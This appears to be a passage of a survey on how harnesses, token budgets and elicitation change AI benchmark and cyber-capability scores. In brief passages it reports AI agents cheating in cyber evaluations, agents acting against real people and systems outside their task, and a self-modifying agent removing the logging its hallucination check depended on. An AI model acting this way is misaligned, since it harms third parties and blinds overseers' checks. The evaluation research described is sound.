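*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest harness effects in the literature. The model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of 350 software problems in one setup and 71.2% in another. Both setups used the same harness, an open-source agent called OpenClaw, and differed only in the adapter, the code that connected OpenClaw to the benchmark. An earlier version of the paper gave success rates of 19.1% and 73.4%, the figures that other researchers usually quote.

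With the bare adapter, the model had to write its changes in a strict text format. A wrong line number or a missing line break could make the whole answer unusable, and the grader could not apply 69.1% of the answers. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and exported the changes automatically, which cut the share of unusable answers to below 1.5%.

The bare setup was a poor test of programming. Among the answers that the grader could apply, about 62% were correct (19.3 out of 30.9), compared with about 72% in the full setup. This suggests that most of the 52-point gain came from getting the answer to the grader in a usable form, although the comparison is imprecise because the tasks with usable answers may have been easier than the rest.

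In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a working harness that gave the model the same tools. The control version kept the full history and stopped when it filled the context window. The other shortened older tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the model kept repeating a failed command. Lewis ran Qwen3.6 on the same 169 tasks with three context window sizes.

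| Context window, in tokens | Solved, control | Solved, with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest context window, the better harness recovered about half of the performance the model lost by not having the largest window. Three other models also solved more tasks with the better harness, and one of them, Devstral, went from 22 to 53. But the better harness made about twice as many model calls as the control in that test, mainly because the control stopped early. The gain disappeared when the context window had ample space, although on another benchmark the model still fixed more individual faults but did not complete more tasks.

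The control was a reasonable harness when its context window was large enough. In a separate check with GPT-5.5, its results matched mini-SWE-agent's on 87.6% of 500 tasks, about the rate Liu and Han found between two runs of one harness. Its low scores with the small window reflect the lack of a basic feature that most current products have. Those scores are still relevant to anyone running a model on a small computer or giving it a task long enough to fill a large window.

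The clearest loss in the Shandong study was for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger pool of tasks. The model sometimes wrote a reply that exceeded the output limit. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that the cut-offs at least partly caused the lower score.

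Other large differences are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues also compared seven harnesses with full adapters, running every combination of harness and model three times on all 350 problems. The gap between the best and worst harness was 10.2 points for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash. The scores are averaged over many more attempts than in most trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

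GenericAgent, which its designers built to save tokens, was the weakest harness for all three models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 71.5% of the problems for $12, while the best harness, Hermes Agent, solved 81.7% for $36. GenericAgent clearly worked, so the difference looks like a real tradeoff between cost and success. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the gaps between harnesses shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points for the three models, closer to what the other trials found.

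Workplace tasks also produced large gaps. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 tasks involving documents in several languages, with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. These scores are the best of three runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher in Codex than in any other harness, so Codex itself was not broken. Both Claude models had their lowest scores there, which suggests a poor fit between Codex and Anthropic's models, possibly because of the software connecting them or because Codex's tools differ from the tools those models usually work with. A programmer who used Claude only in Codex would underestimate Claude.

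### Do stronger models need less help?

If a model can plan its work, search files and recover from mistakes with only a command line, a harness's extra features should matter less. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a November blog post (micjm, 2026), tested this idea with data from the financial software company Ramp, which had run models in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The table shows the three models that lost the most in the generic harness and the three that did best there, with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the company Artificial Analysis.

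| Model | Index | Developer's harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less. The index explained about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304), with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The p-value is probably too low, because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data.

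Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet their losses differ by 9 points. Fable and Opus both come from Anthropic, so their results could reflect Claude Code or Anthropic's training rather than intelligence in general. Each developer's harness is also different, so a small loss can mean either that the model is strong or that its developer's harness adds little.

Other trials give the idea some support. Liu and Han cite *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) for the finding that capable models do as well with only a command line, at lower cost. Of the three models Zheng and colleagues tested, the weakest had by far the largest gap between harnesses. In *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, passed 32.5% of 77 everyday computer tasks in the Codex harness but only 13.0% in the Qwen Code harness.

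*Harnesses pay where models vary* (Foma, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, describes a small trial by the programmer Naresh Jain. GPT-6 Sol built the same web service correctly in ten out of ten attempts both with and without an elaborate harness, but used 10.5 times as many tokens with it. The weaker GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three out of ten attempts without the harness and ten out of ten with it. Luna with the harness cost about $0.27 per successful attempt, less than the $0.41 for Sol without it.

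Luna's failed attempts still passed at least 144 of the 178 checks, so it was already close to succeeding. The harness also supplied precise specifications with worked examples of error handling, so some of the gain came from better information. The improvement on this task was probably real, given the ten attempts, but a single task can't show how often it would happen elsewhere.

There is also direct evidence against the idea. On the workplace tasks that Li and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of any model, but its scores varied by 0.225 between harnesses. GLM-5.1's scores were all below that top score but varied by only 0.009. In Starace's pre-registered test, the strongest Claude model had the smallest gap on easier questions and the largest on harder ones.

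Some of the apparent decline in harness effects comes from tests that are too easy. In the trial by Dan and colleagues, Inkling's success rate was 7.5 points higher with its best harness than with its worst, while the gap for the stronger Kimi K3 was only 1.7 points. But the best harness cut failures by a similar proportion for both models, by 47% for Inkling (from 15.9% to 8.4%) and 43% for Kimi K3 (from 4.0% to 2.3%).

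How much a harness helps probably depends more on the type of help than on the strength of the model. A stronger model can plan and rerun tests without reminders, so a harness that provides them adds little. But even a stronger model cannot recover text that the harness has deleted, or continue after the harness has ended the attempt. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than most of the models in these trials, but it still gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort when the harness let it keep its memory.

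## Cyber tests: what better tools and larger budgets revealed

A harness that withholds a tool or ends attempts early does the most harm when people are reassured by a low score. Cybersecurity tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and governments use the results to judge how dangerous the model could be. In 2024, two Google researchers gave models better tools in one such test. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models a larger token budget. In both cases, models could do much more than earlier tests had suggested.

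### Project Naptime

CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024, included a test that gave models small programs with security flaws and asked for an input that would trigger each flaw. The model saw the whole source file but had to reply with the input alone. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise a failed attempt. Scores were low, and Meta's researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

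Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this format was unrealistically hard, because people who look for such flaws test one idea after another. Their harness, Naptime, let a model browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program while it ran, with up to 16 steps per attempt. A separate part of the harness then checked whether the answer worked.

They announced that top scores had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption" tests, which both involve errors in how a program handles its memory. GPT-4 Turbo achieved both new scores, but its own earlier score on the advanced memory corruption tests, in Meta's paper, was 0.16, not 0.24. The new scores are also the best of 20 attempts. The table separates the effect of the harness from that of repeated attempts for GPT-4 Turbo.

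| Setting | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, repaired tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, Naptime raised the single-attempt score from 0.02 to 0.71. On memory corruption, it raised that score by only 0.04, and most of the gain came from combining tools with many attempts. The 0.32 in the first row is already twice the published 0.16 because Glazunov and Brand added software that detects memory errors more reliably. The last column gives the results after they removed an easy, unintended solution from some of the tests.

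Taking the best of 20 attempts is reasonable here, since a computer can check each answer with certainty and a user can run the system 20 times. Much of the improvement came from removing a handicap, in the sense used earlier, because anyone with access to GPT-4 Turbo could already let it reason in writing, test its answers and try again.

Small changes had large effects on other models. Telling Gemini 1.5 Flash explicitly to find and exploit a flaw raised its best-of-20 score on buffer overflows from 0.26 to 0.72. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 steps instead of 16 raised its best-of-20 score on memory corruption from 0.60 on the original tests to 0.76.

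Every test program contained a flaw, which is not true of real software, and Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could help much in daily security work. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, soon used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in the database software SQLite in time for a fix before release, as Willison recounts in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The team called its results "highly experimental", in a passage that Hasnain quotes in a post also titled *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The team thought a fuzzer tailored to the target, which looks for crashes by trying huge numbers of inputs, would probably work at least as well.

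### Why a large budget needs compaction

The token budget is a harness setting, and until recently changing it rarely affected the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just added cost. Larger budgets began to help more with models released around November 2025.

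An agent without compaction may be unable to use all of a large token budget. Suppose again that each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness counts the whole prompt at every step. A 200,000-token context window fills after 200 steps, when the agent has processed 20.1 million tokens. If its budget was 50 million, the remaining 29.9 million go unused.

If the harness replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, the agent can take about 720 steps before it has used 50 million tokens. Later steps use fewer tokens than they would with the full history, because the prompt stays shorter. The 130,000-token threshold comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical paper on token budgets.

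### Capability as a curve

AISI and Irregular, which also tests models' cyber abilities, each ran its own private tasks with much larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Many of AISI's tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target system.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, the size that McFadyen and colleagues report, that would be about six tasks. A tester with the smaller budget would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability.

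The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A full test costs much more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

One long attempt also provides results for every smaller budget, because testers can look up when the agent first succeeded. If attempt i first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, the success rate at budget t is

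S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / (total number of attempts)

An ordinary benchmark score is one point on this curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends publishing the whole curve and treating the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends.

Longer tasks need more tokens, which helps explain why the curve rises gradually. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person takes. The fitted power law had an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget is therefore too small for the longest tasks, and each increase is enough for a few more of them. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

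### From 5% to 30%

In the March tests, success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

Going from 2 million to 50 million multiplies the budget by 25, which is log₂ 25 = 4.64 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds 25/4.64, or about 5.4, percentage points. With the budget B in millions of tokens, the success rate in per cent is

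S(B) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B/2)

Another doubling, to 100 million tokens, would bring the success rate to about 35%. But the formula gives impossible results at the extremes. Its predicted success rate is negative below about 1 million tokens and exceeds 100% above about 400 billion. A single 400-billion-token attempt would cost about $340,000 at $85 per 100 million tokens, AISI's approximate cost for Claude Opus 4.6.

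The real curve would probably flatten long before then, because a larger budget helps only with tasks the agent could finish if it kept going. Some attempts have already gone wrong in a way the agent cannot repair, and some tasks are too hard for the model at any budget. Results at smaller budgets do not show where these limits begin. AISI also says its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the slope is uncertain too.

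### Cost per success

Irregular proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as successes appear and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests finding the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

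That budget may still be too small to show what a model can do. The table applies the formula above to AISI's illustration, assuming every attempt uses its full budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.2% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 167 million |

Cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. This measure helps show whether a kind of work is affordable, but testing the most a model can do requires the larger budget. Hard tasks differ if no agent can solve them below some minimum budget, because their cost per success is then lowest at a budget above that minimum.

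The 50 million tokens used in one attempt would be enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each of these had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But if the model always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5% of tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on tests outside cybersecurity by dividing a fixed budget among ten attempts. Average success rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Three of the newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split, because they made better use of one long attempt.

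### The cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag exercise usually tests one skill. To test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must complete a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

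AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

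No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no completions, though it would still have seen some progress in the number of steps completed. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data, the newer version levelled off within that limit, at a high average number of steps.

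AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. When an agent gets stuck, the record does not show whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to manage such a long task. A better harness might help if the problem was managing the task.

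By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

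Thesis9 also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public versions may refuse such work. The ranges that Mythos Preview finished had no active defenders either, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Success on a range is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company.

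### Newer models and the measured pace of progress

Newer models gain more from a large budget because they can make progress on tasks where older models get stuck. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. They then estimated how reach, reliability and token use changed with release date, adjusting for task difficulty.

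From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a model could solve a cyber task of average difficulty at all rose by 49 percentage points. The success rate on tasks the models could solve rose by 22 points. Both gains were largest on the harder tasks. Output tokens per solved task fell by about three-quarters.

Newer models can therefore do more even on a small budget, but their advantage is larger on large budgets, where the harder tasks become possible. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

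AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon for cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is less certain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more, so the estimate probably depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task.

Changing the budget can also change the apparent speed of progress. Suppose a model released last year has a horizon of 30 minutes with a small budget and 1 hour with a large one, while this year's model has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. With the small budget, the horizon has grown fourfold, which is a doubling time of 6 months. With the large budget, it has grown fourteenfold, which is a doubling time of just over 3 months.

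In November 2025, AISI estimated that the trend had a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. It later found that, for models released in the year before its study, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that means a 60% higher rate of exponential growth, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 2.9 months.

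AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its long-running trend because it makes old and new models comparable, and because without it the best models solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The small budget is reasonable for this comparison, but the results underestimate what each model can do.

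### Where extra tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
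| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because published tests already use large budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and it varied widely between models.

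On HealthBench, where models answered medical questions with no tools and no patient to examine, a budget more than 600 times as large added only 0.3 points, and all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak.

Lack of feedback cannot fully explain the small gain on HealthBench, though. In half of the HealthBench attempts, the harness gave the model the number of points each answer had earned, and the gain was still only about 0.5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models also had no tools, telling them whether their answers were correct raised the gain from 8.3 to 15.5 points. The HealthBench score did not show which criteria the model had missed, which may have made it hard to use. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible causes, including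 limits in the models' medical knowledge, the automatic grader and their use of a single harness.

Defensive security work may also benefit less from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more computation improved some models' results on capture-the-flag tasks, especially for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Results on security incident investigations did not improve in the same way and depended more on careful use of tools and records. For GPT-5.6 and Fable, refusals could largely determine the scores on offensive tasks, and a larger budget would not fix that.

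### Was the budget large enough?

To see whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. They express the difference as a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth counts as weak if g is below 1 percentage point. In AISI's illustration, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling gives a g of about 18, so a tester at 50 million tokens would know the model could probably do better. In the actual cyber tests, all ten models were still above the 1-point threshold at 50 million tokens.

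This threshold is very sensitive to chance. A g of 1 means a gain of only 0.30 points over the last doubling of the budget, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, one success is worth 0.28 points, so one success in the second half of the budget would leave the curve below the threshold and two would put it above. McFadyen and colleagues present the rule as a description, not a statistical test.

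A flat curve can also mean either that a model is stuck or that it has nearly finished the task. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because the range was too hard for it, while the newer Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. A time limit or poor handling of the history can flatten a curve too. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped making further progress.

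Readers often cannot check what budget a benchmark score was based on. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark results did not state a token limit. *CT0* (2026) argues that a score on the cyber benchmark Cybench "measures the budget as much as the model" when the budget is not reported. Its own tests allow one attempt of at most five steps per question. That is too little to find a model's limits, but readers can interpret the score because the budget is stated.

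### AISI's elicitation protocol

Testers can change many things besides the budget, and trying many changes at once makes it easy to mistake luck for improvement. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist for testing such changes. Researchers establish a baseline, run a small pilot study and specify how they will analyse the results. They also guard against data leakage, where information from the test tasks gets into the prompts or tools and inflates the score. They report failed ideas as well as successful ones within AISI, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

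The checklist also covers how to build a good harness, which involves fixing obvious failures, making sure the model has suitable tools, and trying prompting methods that might help. AISI treats its advice on the more intuitive parts of this work as provisional. Guidance for outside testers, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026), also includes elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation.

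For Naptime, Glazunov and Brand also ran a baseline that combined Meta's original prompt with the better error detection, so readers can separate the effect of the error detection from that of the new tools.

Elicitation can also push a score too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success achieved by cheating may be weak evidence of the skill the task was meant to measure, so testers need to check how the agent reached its answer.

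Tools that make a test more realistic can also make it dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. Because an attacker would not face those controls, some scores may now understate what an attacker could do with the same model.

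## How harnesses change after a model is released

Google's researchers and AISI changed harnesses to see what a model could do. People who use coding agents get a changed harness without asking, because most of these products update automatically or prompt users to upgrade. A model can therefore perform differently a week after its release even though its weights have not changed.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

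*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses in the year to February 2026. OpenHands CLI averaged 1.5 a week, while Qwen Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode averaged between 10 and 18. Two conventional programming tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, averaged less than one. The counts appear to include preview and nightly builds, so a typical user would see fewer updates.

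The researchers tested whether updates make an agent better by running 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code, a harness made by Alibaba, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

On average, a release solved 30.5% of the problems. Scores fluctuated between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, scored 39%.

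Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute these swings to changes in the code, because two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7% of problems. But with disagreement on the other 12.3%, chance alone would give each release's average a standard deviation of √(0.123/200), or about 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then typically differ by about 10 points. The actual difference was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but by less than 16 points.

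The researchers also excluded v0.0.11 from the range because a bug severely restricted the agent's tools. Anyone who installed that release probably had a much weaker agent, even though the model was the same.

Token use did trend clearly upward, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Later releases sent a starting prompt about 8% longer and took 18% more turns. Since the harness resends the history on every turn, those two changes would increase token use by roughly 40% at most, so longer tool outputs or a few very long attempts probably account for the rest.

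Some increases were sudden. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after v0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of problems, but used 52% more tokens. Its programmers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automatic tests, which check whether the software works but not how well an agent performs with it.

The study covers one harness and one fairly weak model, and the ten-minute limit may have hurt the harness's later releases, which took more turns. Still, it is good evidence that months of ordinary development don't necessarily make a harness better at drawing out a model's abilities.

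### Searching for a better harness automatically

Programmers often release a harness change because it looks like an improvement, whereas an automated search tests each change first. A model diagnoses failed attempts from their records and rewrites part of the harness. Software runs the new version on a set of tasks and stores the code with its score. The model then revises one of the stored versions, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

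*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind, in which the agent rewrote its own code. The first agent could do little more than run commands and view or replace whole files. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent studied its own test records, proposed one new feature and added it to a copy of itself. The copy had to pass a basic test on 10 tasks before it attempted 50 more, and the most promising copies went on to 200.

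The archive kept every agent that could still edit code, even if its score had dropped. This mattered because scores dropped twice along the line of agents that led to the best one. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse, since one bad change made every later improvement harder.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text, and it began making several attempts and having a model pick the best. One run took about two weeks, and the model use was expensive.

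Most of this 30-point gain came about because the starting agent lacked features that other harnesses already had. The final agent scored about as well as the best open-source harness whose results the benchmark's team had checked, and worse than the best closed ones. Scores on the tasks that guided the search also overstated the improvement. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

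A search can also raise the score by interfering with the measurement. When the researchers used the system to reduce hallucination in a side experiment, one agent removed the logging that the hallucination check relied on, so the check could no longer detect hallucinations.

Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of up to 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, but the systems used different models, so the scores don't show how much the search methods have improved. Some agents now change their harnesses without a separate search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

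Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, assigned a separate coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to improve a harness. The agent could search a folder containing the code, scores and full records of every earlier version. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours.

In text classification, the best harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the agent could read the full records, 41.3% when it could see only code and scores, and 38.7% when it could see code, scores and written summaries. A summary may record that an attempt failed but omit the detail that explains why, and compaction has the same weakness.

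The table compares the final results with the best hand-built alternative that Lee and colleagues list.

| Task | Best hand-built | Found by search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 40.9% | 48.6% | +7.7 |
| Olympiad mathematics, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% | +0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% | −5.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% | +2.1 |

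The paper reports a gain of 4.7 points in mathematics over models with no access to solved examples. A standard search tool that retrieved five examples gave 4.0 of those points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% score using that harness's public code, and the next best hand-built harness scored 75.3%.

For the first two tasks, the final test used new problems. On Terminal-Bench 2, the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, because the researchers thought the benchmark was too small to divide. They checked the harness code for leaked answers, but that wouldn't reveal a harness that happened to suit those tasks. The text classification result is more convincing, because the same harness also had the best average on nine datasets not used in the search, 73.1% against 70.2% for the best alternative.

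Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got much better. If so, a new model can help an older one do more by writing it a better harness. Haiku 4.5 had already been released when Opus 4.6 helped find the harness with which Haiku scored 37.6%.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on the ARC-AGI-3 games. They did three independent runs for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each run, the model wrote a harness from a minimal starting kit, played five games with it and received the full record. It then revised the harness, played the same five games and revised it again. The researchers tested all three versions on those five games and on 20 others for which the model had received no feedback. This came to 2,025 evaluations,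 and the whole programme cost at least $18,129.

The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games and by 2.80 points on the other 20. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit on unfamiliar games. Scores on those games rose in 15 runs and fell in 12. Some of these changes are luck, since the scores from ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points.

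The two gains differ by 5.62 points, with an interval of 1.78 to 9.77. Before any revision, the scores on the two groups of games were nearly the same, about 26% and 25%, so the practice games were not much easier to begin with. The models therefore fit their changes to the games they had seen.

The largest changes included both gains and losses. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed problems with its move budget and memory, and its score on the unfamiliar games rose from 29% to 54%. In another, it replaced a continuing chain of model calls with separate calls and limited notes, which was much the same mistake as the one in the official harness. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 44% to 22%.

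The models could have kept an earlier version but never did. Each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Every revision was a response to evidence from particular games and passed basic checks, but, as with Qwen Code, that didn't ensure that the agent got better.

Lehmann and Vahdati would have gotten better results by using whichever of the three versions scored best on the practice games. The average gain on the other games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68. This rule would have kept the original harness in nine runs and reduced losses from 12 to 5. They thought of it after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

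The study ran only two rounds of revision, compared with 20 for Meta-Harness and 80 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and neither of those systems had to accept every change. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting a model's latest revision than against automated search in general. Lehmann and Vahdati also cite RRSI, which runs for 20 to 40 rounds with strict rules for accepting changes. Its gains did carry over to new tasks.

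People can still build far better harnesses for some of these models than the models build for themselves. The final harnesses that Claude Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 40% on the 20 games, but it has scored 100% in harnesses that people steered, including Nvidia's AVO. The comparison favors people, who could often study all the public games first. GPT-6 Astra needed much less help, and its own harnesses scored between 92.6% and 97.6%.

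A better harness did not help every model. Two weaker models, Terra and Luna, did not score higher when the researchers gave them Sol's harnesses. A strong model may be able to find hidden ability in a weaker one, but only if the weaker model has that ability.

### Training a model inside a harness

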